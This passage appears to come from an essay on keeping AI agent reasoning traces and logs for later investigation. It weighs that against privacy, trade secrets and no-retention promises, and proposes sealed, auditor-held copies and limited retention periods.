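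Redwood accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it. I think reporting depth as a multiple would address much of the concern about sharing it, since a competitor couldn't reconstruct a model just from knowing that it is twice as deep as another. Investigators couldn't use a range of depths to determine the depth of the model behind a particular log, though, unless the company matched the figures to model names.

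### Objections to keeping more

The most obvious objection to recording more is privacy. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier version of the standard, requires any tool that captures prompts and answers to let users turn off that capture, partly because people may type personal information. Since a cache can reveal the text it was computed from, deleting a conversation but keeping its cache wouldn't reliably delete what the user wrote.

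Reasoning text can also contain passwords and confidential instructions. An operator can remove these before storing a trace, but the edited trace will no longer replay correctly. A sensible compromise is to keep an edited copy for everyday reading and a sealed original for replay.

Sealing means encrypting the record so that no single person can open it. The operator might split the key with an outside auditor, for example, so that both have to agree before anyone can read the record. If the operator also gives the auditor a short code computed from the record on the day of the run, the auditor can later check that nobody has changed the record. The parties need to agree in advance on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to open it.

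Limited retention reduces the harm from a leak. The freight company might keep readable logs for 30 days and the sealed replay package for six months, and suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a problem. But some problems take longer than that to discover.

Providers also want to protect trade secrets, but a competitor would need many traces to train a model on them. This concern is therefore a stronger argument against publishing traces in bulk or disclosing architectural details than against showing an auditor the reasoning behind one booking.

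Promises not to keep data are harder to reconcile with investigation, because a provider that has agreed to retain nothing can't keep even a sealed copy. Encrypted reasoning blocks in the customer's log partly solve this if the contract specifies when the provider must decrypt them for an investigation. Without such a term, the customer may be storing blocks that nobody will ever decrypt for them.

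A customer that has promised its users not to keep their data can't store the blocks. It can still record times, token counts and the model's version. An investigator could then tell that the agent reasoned at length before a booking, but not what it reasoned about.
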